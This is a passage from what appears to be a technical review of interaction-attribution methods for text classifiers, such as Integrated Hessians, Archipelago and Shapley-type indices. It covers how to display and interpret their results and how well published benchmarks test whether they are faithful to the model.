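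Either sign of an interaction is easy to explain after seeing it. Janizek and colleagues describe "good script" as intuitively positive and "better suited", from a sentence about a film better suited to the small screen, as intuitively negative. They seem to be judging both signs by the sentiment of the phrase. For "a good", which has a negative interaction in another favourable review, they suggest saturation, an effect of larger groups, or an unintuitive pattern the model has learned. They also wonder whether a positive value for "this english" reflects a preference for English films in the data. These hypotheses are reasonable, but the matrix alone isn't enough to test them.

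The sign also depends on which output the analyst explains. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (Lu, Ma and Zhang, 2023) explains the probability of "negative" for a review that a classifier labels negative, and reports a positive interaction between "not" and "funny". Explaining the "positive" logit instead would normally give this pair a negative value, like "not good" in the table. A plot should therefore name the class it explains as well as the scale.

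### Should users see the interaction or the total?

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu argue in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020) that explanations should not show users departures from additivity. They ran their own explanation of the phrase with four adjectives and found that both IH and the Shapley-Taylor index gave positive values to pairs such as "bad" and "awful". Someone who saw these values might conclude that the classifier had handled the phrase incorrectly, even though it correctly predicted a negative review. They propose using non-additivity only to detect which words interact, and then reporting how much those words contribute together.

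Their method, Archipelago, has a separate component for each step. ArchDetect makes the four-way comparison for every pair, once with the rest of the sentence present and once with it absent. It squares the two results and averages them. It then takes the highest-ranked pairs and merges any that share a word, so every word ends up in exactly one group. ArchAttribute gives each group $I$ the change in output when only that group is present:

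$$\phi(I) = v(I) - v(\emptyset)$$

For "dull" and "clumsy" this is −3, which agrees with the sentiment of the phrase. For "not bad" it is +1.

The grouping affects the result. For the earlier example "not very good", ArchDetect's scores are 16.0 for "not" and "good", 1.6 for "not" and "very", and 0.8 for "very" and "good". If the analyst keeps only the top pair, the groups are "not good" with −1.5 and "very" with 0, which add up to −1.5 instead of −2.5. Keeping the top two pairs merges all three words into one group worth −2.5, which gives the right total but no longer divides the score. Tsang and colleagues offer a slider for changing the number of pairs. In one of their examples, "predictable" and "but" start out negative and turn positive once they merge with "jumps" and "with style". The positive score belongs to the whole group and doesn't mean that either word has become positive.

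Tsang and colleagues compared methods on a BERT classifier by correlating each method's values for phrases with the Treebank's human sentiment labels. They used only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's values. The correlation was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.286 for the Shapley-Taylor index and 0.128 for IH. Methods that couldn't handle larger groups were tested only on pairs.

This comparison supports the claim that IH values are a poor guide to the sentiment of a phrase, but it doesn't show that they measure interactions inaccurately. The correct interaction for "dull" and "clumsy" is +1, but people would label the phrase negative, so a method that gave the correct value would score worse. Integrated Gradients (IG), which reports no interactions, reached 0.737 in the same test. The labels also describe how people read the phrases, so an accurate explanation of a classifier that scores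 them differently would do worse on the test.

Janizek and colleagues replied in an appendix that the comparison was "faulty" because ArchAttribute measures a group's total contribution. They prove that its value equals a group Shapley value, the average change in output when the whole group is added to different selections of the other words. They assume in the proof that the group doesn't interact with anything outside it, so the change is the same for every selection. This assumption may not hold when the analyst cuts off the ranking early. For example, adding "not good" changes the logit by −1.5 when "very" is absent and by −2.5 when it is present, so the group Shapley value is −2, while ArchAttribute gives −1.5.

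The reply seems right about what the two numbers measure, and Janizek and colleagues concede that both can be of interest. But Tsang and colleagues' worry about users remains, since a +1 beside two criticisms is confusing without an explanation. Group totals can also mislead. "Not bad" would have the same total of +1 if each word added 0.5, so the total doesn't show that "not" reverses the effect of "bad". Showing each word's stand-alone effect next to the total avoids both problems. For "dull" and "clumsy", a reader would see −2, −2 and −3, and could work out the overlap without interpreting a signed interaction.

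### Phrase scores from a parse tree

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, also score groups of words, but they take the groups from a parse tree, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. This keeps the number of groups small and ensures that they are phrases a reader would recognise. For each group $S$, let $z_S$ be the change from baseline to input in the embeddings of that group, with zeros for everything else. The method averages the slope of the model in the direction of $z_S$ along the straight path $\gamma(\alpha)$ from baseline to input:

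$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big) \cdot \frac{z_S}{\lVert z_S\rVert}\, d\alpha$$

The software takes the absolute value of $\mathrm{IDG}(S)$ for every group $S$ in the tree, down to single embedding numbers, and rescales these values so that they sum to 1. Sikdar and colleagues call the result a group's dividend. A phrase's importance is its own dividend plus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. Importance is therefore never negative, and a phrase scores at least as high as any of its parts. Colours show the sign of $\mathrm{IDG}(S)$ separately.

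This separation avoids the confusion over signs, but the method doesn't measure interactions in the sense of departures from additivity. The integral can be rewritten as

$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \frac{1}{\lVert z_S\rVert}\sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i$$

so it depends only on the IG attributions and the lengths of the embedding changes. The classifier that reverses "bad" after "not" and the additive classifier with logit $1.25a - 0.25b$ have the same IG attributions. With one variable per word, both give "not" a dividend of 0.57, "bad" 0.11 and the pair 0.32. The pair's dividend is positive even in the classifier that has no interaction.

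A phrase's own dividend can be tiny. Sikdar and colleagues report importances for "Frenetic but not really funny", which the language model XLNet classified as negative. "Not really funny" scores 0.454, and its three words score 0.165, 0.099 and 0.189, which sum to 0.453. "Frenetic but" scores 0.407, and its words sum to 0.406. The individual embedding numbers account for almost all of each phrase's importance because each token has 768 of them, and taking absolute values stops them from cancelling.

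Sikdar and colleagues tested XLNet and BERT classifiers on film reviews from the Treebank and IMDB and on Yelp reviews, looking mainly at sentences with negation. In one Yelp review, "Nice atmosphere" has a positive score, but the next sentence, "Cheeseburger was not all that", makes the whole review negative. They take this as evidence that the method captures the interaction. An additive classifier would produce the same pattern if the second sentence's negative effect were larger than the first's positive effect. The scores are better read as a summary of how much each phrase contributes.

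### Does "not" act on "bad"?

In "not bad", "not" modifies "bad", but a symmetric matrix can't show which word modifies the other. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) objects that symmetric methods assume both words contribute equally, and suggests directed scores for pairs such as "plot" and "fun". Several methods now draw arrows between words, but the meaning of an arrow varies between methods.

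Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, draw an arrow from one word to another to show how much the second word contributes when the first is present. For a two-word review, the arrow's value is half of that contribution, because the first word is already present in only half of the orders in which the words can be added. "Not" raises the logit by 3 when "bad" is present, so the arrow from "bad" to "not" is +1.5. "Bad" raises it by 1.5 when "not" is present, so the opposite arrow is +0.75. The two arrows differ because the words have unequal stand-alone effects. Even in an additive classifier, the arrows are usually nonzero.

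These arrows are more useful for finding redundancy. Masoomi and colleagues explain a classifier's negative prediction for "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". No arrow connects "worst" and "awful", so each loses its influence when the other is present. "Surprisingly" also has no influence when "worst" is present, but "worst" still matters when "surprisingly" is present. A single interaction value for that pair couldn't show which word makes the other redundant.

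Lu and colleagues instead measure how the presence of one word changes another word's contribution, which they call an asymmetric interaction. But for two single words, their formula gives the same value in both directions, because it averages four-way comparisons that don't change when the words trade places, using weights that depend only on how many other words are present. A worked example in Baniecki and colleagues also has equal values in both directions. Lu and colleagues report that in "you might not buy the ideas" the arrow from "might" to "not" is stronger than the reverse, but this difference may come from estimating the values with 500 random samples.

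A meta-attribution measures how much one word changes another word's attribution. When the underlying attribution method is IG, the first word's effect on the second can differ from the second's effect on the first. The table compares the meta-attributions in each direction for the two networks that give the same four scores for "not bad".

| Method | Network | "bad" → "not" | "not" → "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
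| Masoomi and colleagues | either | +1.5 | +0.75 |
| Lu and colleagues | either | +1.75 | +1.75 |
| Meta-attributions of IG | interaction $3.5ab$ | +1.75 | +1.75 |
| Meta-attributions of IG | interaction $3.5a^2b$ | +2.33 | +1.17 |

None of these arrows shows that "not" grammatically modifies "bad". In the last row, the larger value points towards "not" because the formula squares the degree of presence of "not". Readers should check what an arrow measures before saying that one word acts on another.

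### Once or twice, and in which colour?

A symmetric heat map shows each pair twice, once above the diagonal and once below it, so comparing only one of the two cells with a main effect on the diagonal understates the pair's interaction by half.

Some plotting functions already double the off-diagonal values, including *sv_interaction*, which plots SHAP interaction values in the programming language R. It would show 3.5 for "not" and "bad", while each of the pair's two cells in the SHAP matrix contains 1.75. Adding both halves of a doubled matrix would count every interaction twice, so a caption should specify whether the numbers are per cell or per pair.

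The diagonal needs a label too. The sample code on PyPI sets it to zero before drawing the matrix, to make the off-diagonal values easier to see. A reader who doesn't know this could think the blank diagonal means that no word has an effect of its own. Drawing those cells in grey would avoid the problem. Colours also need a key. In the Python library shapiq, one type of plot uses red for positive interactions, which is easy to misread in a sentiment task, where red may suggest criticism.

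Long texts make the full matrix impractical. Lu and colleagues give an average length of about 19 words for test reviews from the Treebank and 136 for Yelp. The matrix for a 19-word review has 361 cells covering 171 different pairs, while the matrix for a 136-word review has 18,496 cells covering 9,180 pairs. Path Explain can limit its plot to the strongest pairs, and its sample code plots five. That is less than 3% of the pairs in the shorter review, and the plot doesn't show whether the weaker interactions add up to more than these five.

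Baniecki and colleagues recommend starting with the attributions and then looking at the interactions behind one of them. This reduces 361 cells to a single row of 19, which adds up to the word's attribution. Janizek and colleagues plot such a row for "nonprofessional", in a sentence praising a director for getting realistic performances from a mainly nonprofessional cast. Under IH, the word has a negative main effect, but its interactions with the rest of the sentence outweigh it, so its positive attribution depends on the context.

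It is unclear how well people understand any of these displays. The papers that introduced IH, Archipelago and Integrated Directional Gradients include no user studies. Sikdar and colleagues left out experiments with human judges because an explanation that people find strange may reflect a problem with the data, the classifier or the explanation method. That is a good reason not to measure accuracy by people's approval, but comprehension would be easier to test. Researchers could show people a matrix for a classifier with known rules and ask them to predict how the score changes when a word is removed.

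## Do the reported interactions match what the model does?

A matrix can be easy to read and still be wrong about the classifier. To check it, researchers need a model whose interactions they already know, and they don't know those of ordinary sentiment classifiers. They have instead used invented data and artificial languages, as well as English sentences, where the right answer is less certain.

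### Invented data

Janizek and colleagues adapted a benchmark for attribution methods called Remove and Retrain. The original version removes the features a method ranks highest, retrains the network without them, and measures how much the predictions get worse. This doesn't work for interactions because removing a feature also removes its main effect. In $x_1 + x_2 + 0.1x_3x_4$, the only interaction is between $x_3$ and $x_4$, but removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ worsens the predictions far more than removing $x_3$ and $x_4$.

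They therefore changed the labels and left the features alone. Their data had 10 features, drawn independently from a normal distribution. The label was a weighted sum of 20 terms, each a function $g$ of two features:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{20} \alpha_k\, g(x_{k,1}, x_{k,2})$$

A trained three-layer ReLU network explained over 99% of the variance in the label. The benchmark then multiplied a method's highest-ranked terms by random noise, one after another, and retrained the network five times at each step. The error rises faster when the method ranks the largest terms first.

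This test used five choices of $g$: the product, the maximum, the minimum, and the cosine and hyperbolic tangent of the sum. In all five, Integrated Hessians (IH) raised the error faster than ArchDetect, Neural Interaction Detection, the input Hessian and contextual decomposition, a method that splits a network's internal signals by feature. IH did about as well as the Shapley Interaction Index and the Shapley-Taylor index.

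This is good evidence that IH can find the large interactions in a small problem, but not that the values have the right size. When $g$ is the product, for example, leakage halves every pair's value, which leaves their order unchanged. Each dataset also uses only one form of interaction, so the test doesn't measure how well IH ranks a mixture of forms.

In the other four datasets, the terms combine stand-alone effects with interactions. For example, with a zero baseline and both features equal to 1, $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ is 0.96, which is the sum of two stand-alone effects of 0.76 each and an interaction of −0.56. The benchmark scrambles the whole term but counts this as removing an interaction.

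Janizek and colleagues also tested whether IH depends on what a network has learned. They trained a network on the ten pairwise products of five features and ranked the interactions by their IH values. They compared this ranking with those from a network with random weights and from one trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation was 0 in both cases, as it should be. But a method that returned random numbers would also get a correlation of 0, so this check rules out only methods that ignore the network.

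One check of Integrated Hessians (IH) used real data and a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. IH found a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, and external data on the two drugs agreed (p = 0.0002). This tests the model and the explanation together, for only one pair of drugs.

### Networks that learned a grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema used artificial languages, in which the rules determine which symbols depend on each other. They generated strings that followed the rules and corrupted copies that broke them, and trained small networks to tell the two apart. The networks reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test strings. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can't reach this accuracy with shortcuts, so it must have learned the rules. The published results are for an LSTM, a type of network that reads one symbol at a time,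 and transformers gave similar results.

There were three languages:

- In the identity rule language, the first two symbols must be the same and the rest are random. The only interaction that matters is between the first two.
- In Dyck-2, the strings consist of round and square brackets that must be properly nested, as in "([])". Each bracket should interact with its partner.
- In the palindrome language, the second half mirrors the first, so each symbol should interact with its mirror image.

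For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with the other symbols and noted the position of the correct partner. The Average Relative Rank (ARR) is

$$\mathrm{ARR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{I}} \frac{R(\Gamma_i)_j}{N-1}$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of correct pairs, $N$ is the length of the string, and $R(\Gamma_i)_j$ is the rank of symbol $j$ in row $i$ of the matrix, counted from 0 for the lowest value. A method that always puts the correct partner first scores 1, and a random matrix scores about 0.5.

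They combined each method with several baselines. One was a zero embedding. Another, for the last two languages, replaced every symbol with a different one while keeping the string well-formed, for example by swapping round and square brackets. The other two baselines in the table below average over sampled strings, either well-formed or corrupted, as Expected Hessians does. Group ablation, the simplest method, measures how much the output drops when two symbols are replaced together.

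| Language | Baseline | IH | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley Interaction Index | Group ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rule | zero | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Identity rule | well-formed strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity rule | corrupted strings | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Dyck-2 | zero | 0.591 | 0.583 | 0.555 | 0.684 |
| Dyck-2 | swapped symbols | 0.837 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
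| Dyck-2 | well-formed strings | 0.723 | 0.876 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Dyck-2 | corrupted strings | 0.665 | 0.820 | 0.895 | 0.884 |
| Palindromes | zero | 0.505 | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.450 |
| Palindromes | swapped symbols | 0.637 | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.980 |
| Palindromes | well-formed strings | 0.693 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Palindromes | corrupted strings | 0.535 | 0.917 | 0.892 | 0.943 |

In a string of 20 brackets, a score of 0.837 means the correct partner ranks about three places below the top on average. The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93 on the identity rule, better than IH with a zero baseline. But it did no better than chance on the other two languages (0.413 and 0.523).

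### Does Integrated Hessians "consistently" fail?

Jumelet and Zuidema's results don't quite support their conclusion that Archipelago and IH "consistently fail" to retrieve the correct interactions. On the identity rule, IH scored a perfect 1.00 with well-formed baselines, as did Archipelago with corrupted ones. IH scored above 0.5 in ten of its eleven results, although one of those scores, 0.505, is hardly different from chance.

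IH never fully recovered the rules of the two harder languages and usually did worse than the Shapley-type indices, but the comparison depends on the baseline. With a zero baseline, IH was roughly level with these indices on all three languages, because they did badly too. With the other baselines, it tied with Shapley-Taylor once and did worse seven times. Better baselines helped the Shapley-type indices much more than they helped IH.

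One likely reason is that, if the baseline consists of real symbols, the Shapley-type methods run the network only on strings of real symbols. IH also uses points between two symbols, such as a mixture of a round and a square bracket. The network never saw such mixtures in training, and we can't infer from its perfect accuracy how it treats them. Numerical error could also have contributed, since Jumelet and Zuidema don't report whether the IH entries added up to the correct total.

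An idealised classifier that outputs 1 when the first two symbols match and 0 otherwise helps explain the difference between 1.00 and 0.31 on the identity rule. Suppose the input starts with "bb" and the baseline with "aa". The output is 1 for "aa", 0 for "ba", 0 for "ab" and 1 for "bb", so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. With a corrupted baseline such as "ac", only "bb" gives 1, so the interaction is 1. It is zero if the baseline has a "b" in one of the two positions, as two thirds of the corrupted strings do when the language has three equally common symbols. On average, the interaction is 4/3 with well-formed baselines and only 1/3 with corrupted ones. An interaction that weak may be hard to distinguish from IH's errors between symbols, although the Shapley-type indices still detected it every time.

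Jumelet and Zuidema don't specify whether the ranking uses signed values or absolute sizes, but their result for group ablation on Dyck-2 suggests signed values. If both brackets of a matching pair change from round to square, the string stays well-formed, so the output should barely drop. Changing two brackets that don't belong together breaks the string and should cause a large drop. Matching pairs therefore have the smallest drops, and group ablation can only score 1.000 if the ranking puts the smallest drop first. With signed values, a strong interaction with the wrong sign comes last, which could explain scores far below chance, such as Archipelago's 0.24 on the identity rule with well-formed baselines. In a sentiment classifier, the same metric would put "not" and "good" at the bottom of the ranking because their interaction is negative.

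### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema ran a test on natural language using RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model trained further on CoLA, a collection of English sentences labeled acceptable or unacceptable. They kept only sentences of at most 14 tokens in which no word was split into pieces, about 60% of the validation set.

Nobody knows which words should interact in this model, so the evaluation used dependency trees as a substitute. A dependency tree links each word to a parent, the word it grammatically depends on. For example, in "I mixed the sugar into the butter", the parent of "sugar" is "mixed". A method scored well if it ranked each word's interaction with its parent highly.

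| Baseline | IH | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley Interaction Index | Group ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.577 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.702 |
| padding token | 0.516 | 0.708 | 0.668 | 0.757 |
| random words, drawn separately | not tested | 0.704 | 0.714 | 0.518 |
| random words, drawn jointly | not tested | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.491 |

In a 14-token sentence, IH ranks the parent about five or six places below the top, compared with six or seven for a random matrix. The best score, 0.757, corresponds to about three places below the top.

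The results on artificial languages did not carry over to English. The zero baseline was among the worst choices for brackets and palindromes, but IH and both Shapley-type indices scored best with it on English. On the artificial languages, IH performed about as well as those indices when all of them used a zero baseline, but on English it fell well behind. Jumelet and Zuidema call this difficulty the Attribution Generalisation problem. They suggest that tests on small artificial languages may not predict how a method performs on a large language model, or that RoBERTa may rely less on dependency structure than they expected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

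The second explanation is quite plausible because dependency trees are an imperfect standard, as they acknowledge. Combining words that are not parent and child may help a classifier. In "the girl admired themselves", the error is a mismatch between "girl" and "themselves", but the parent of both words is "admired". The same problem would arise in sentiment analysis. The parser they used, spaCy, normally attaches both "not" and "bad" to "was" in "this movie was not bad", so a method that correctly reported a strong interaction between "not" and "bad" would score lower.

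A high score doesn't prove that a method measures interactions, either. Group ablation got the best result on English, but it measures the total effect of replacing two words, including each word's separate effect. In an additive classifier, it would rank a word's possible partners by their separate effects alone. If parents, which are often verbs, tend to have different effects from other words, group ablation could score above chance even if no words interacted.

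Jumelet and Zuidema also found only a weak correlation (0.14) between this score and the model's prediction of whether a sentence is acceptable. The score fell as sentences got longer, with a correlation of −0.38 for group ablation. They explain that a word's largest interaction is less likely to be with its parent when there are more words to choose from. That would make the parent rank first less often, but it would not by itself lower the ARR, which measures relative position and has a chance level of about 0.5 at any length. Perhaps the models rely less on parents in longer sentences, or the parser makes more mistakes.

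### Newer tests on text

Baniecki and colleagues tested their meta-attributions on eight versions of the language model Gemma 3, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used 21 prompts, each containing two to four word pairs that people had marked as belonging together. In one prompt, the task is to identify the sentiment of a travel review that includes "not bad". They measured how many of the marked pairs ranked among the strongest interactions, using cutoffs of 15% or less. They did not test IH.

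Baniecki and colleagues compare meta-attributions with AttnLRP, which gives one number per token. They score a pair under AttnLRP by taking the absolute value of the sum of its two numbers, so numbers with opposite signs cancel and the pair ranks low. They chose this case deliberately because an attribution method can't detect the interaction in it, but the choice also gives meta-attributions an advantage.

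The marked pairs also reflect what people expect, and a language model may combine other words. Baniecki and colleagues call the test a "qualitative showcase" and say a rigorous comparison would need to measure faithfulness to the model, for example by inserting and deleting pairs of tokens. They found a significant difference between models trained to follow instructions and those that weren't, but not between model sizes. They attribute the difference to the models without this training misunderstanding some prompts.

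Their test on models that match images with text has a clearer standard. It puts four labeled pictures, such as a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, into a grid. The score is the share of the total interaction that falls between each word and the correct picture, and a random method gets 0.25. With all four words in the text, meta-attributions of attention scores reached 0.90 on CLIP, compared with 0.86 for the gradient-based interaction method exCLIP and 0.25 for the attention scores alone. The score measures only how the interactions are distributed, so doubling them all wouldn't change it.

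Kang and colleagues come closer to testing the values. Their sentiment test uses DistilBERT and film reviews, with words as features. They turn each explanation into a formula that predicts the classifier's logit when some words are masked, and compare its predictions with the real logits on 10,000 random masks per review. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the logits that the formula explains. SPEX scored higher than all the other methods, including Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and several that give one number per word. A related index, Faith-Banzhaf, came close when it included larger groups of words, but the computation it needed grew quickly. Kang and colleagues did not test IH.

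An explanation predicts the logit for a masked review by adding up the values of the words and pairs that remain, so we can easily work out how well IH would do on the two-word review "not bad".

| Explanation | Neither | "not" | "bad" | "not bad" | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual logit | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | +1 | |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | +1.25 | −0.25 | +1 | −0.31 |
| IH | 0 | +0.375 | −1.125 | +1 | 0.67 |
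| Möbius split, Shapley-Taylor | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | +1 | 1 |

A negative $R^2$ means that always predicting the average logit would be more accurate. IH clearly improves on Integrated Gradients, but leakage makes both of its one-word predictions wrong by 0.875. A ranking test could not detect this error, because a two-word review has only one pair to rank.

### Has anyone checked the main effects?

None of these tests scores the main effects. Remove and Retrain, the ARR and the Gemma test all rank pairs, and the image test measures only how the interactions are distributed. Tsang and colleagues created test functions that contain 40 separate main effects as well as interactions, but used them to compare methods for detecting interactions.

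A method can rank interactions perfectly and still report main effects that are far from the stand-alone effects. In the idealised classifier for the identity rule, with "aa" as the baseline and "bb" as the input, each symbol has a stand-alone effect of −1. If the classifier combines the two symbols as a product along the path, IH gives each symbol a main effect of −0.5 and the pair an interaction of +1 instead of +2. IH's ARR would still be 1.00 because the interactions with all other symbols are zero.

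$R^2$ depends on both the main effects and the pair values, so one explanation can have a higher $R^2$ than another but worse main effects, as Faith-Shap does compared with Shapley-Taylor on $x_1x_2x_3$.

Baniecki and colleagues came closest to a direct check when they found leakage in their small transformer for adding and subtracting, but they published only four example sums.

### What a proper check would need

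Checking IH's diagonal entry requires a definition of its correct value. Under the definition that Janizek and colleagues give, the entry can only be wrong through numerical error, so a useful test has to compare it with something measured independently. The obvious choice is the word's stand-alone effect, which can be measured without knowing the classifier's rules. An analyst can also measure how much the logit changes when the word is removed from the full review. For a 19-word review, measuring both effects for every word takes 40 runs of the classifier: 19 with a single word, 19 with one word missing, one with the full review and one with the baseline. Comparing the diagonal entries with both sets of measurements would show which set they resemble more, if either.

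The results should be in logits and include how often the sign is wrong. A correlation alone isn't enough, because it would still be perfect if every main effect were half the correct size.

The classifier also has to make sensible predictions when words are missing. Otherwise, a difference between the two numbers could come from how it handles strange inputs. Masking random words in a sentiment classifier's training reviews would help, as similar training did for the addition network, but it would not help at the points between a masked word and a real one.

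Measuring stand-alone effects shows whether IH differs from them, but not why. To find the cause, researchers would need a network whose function they know everywhere, including between the baseline and the input. Jumelet and Zuidema call this kind of network, built by hand instead of trained, a glass box. Their own networks are grey boxes, because the researchers know which rule each network follows but not how it calculates its output.

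A glass-box sentiment classifier could contain a few words with fixed effects and a few that only reverse or strengthen their neighbours. It should mix interactions of different forms, such as products and ReLU units, because leakage depends on the form. Some interactions should involve three words, and some words should take part in several interactions with the same sign, so that leakage adds up instead of cancelling. Researchers could then calculate the exact IH matrix and compare it with the software's result, which would separate leakage from numerical error.
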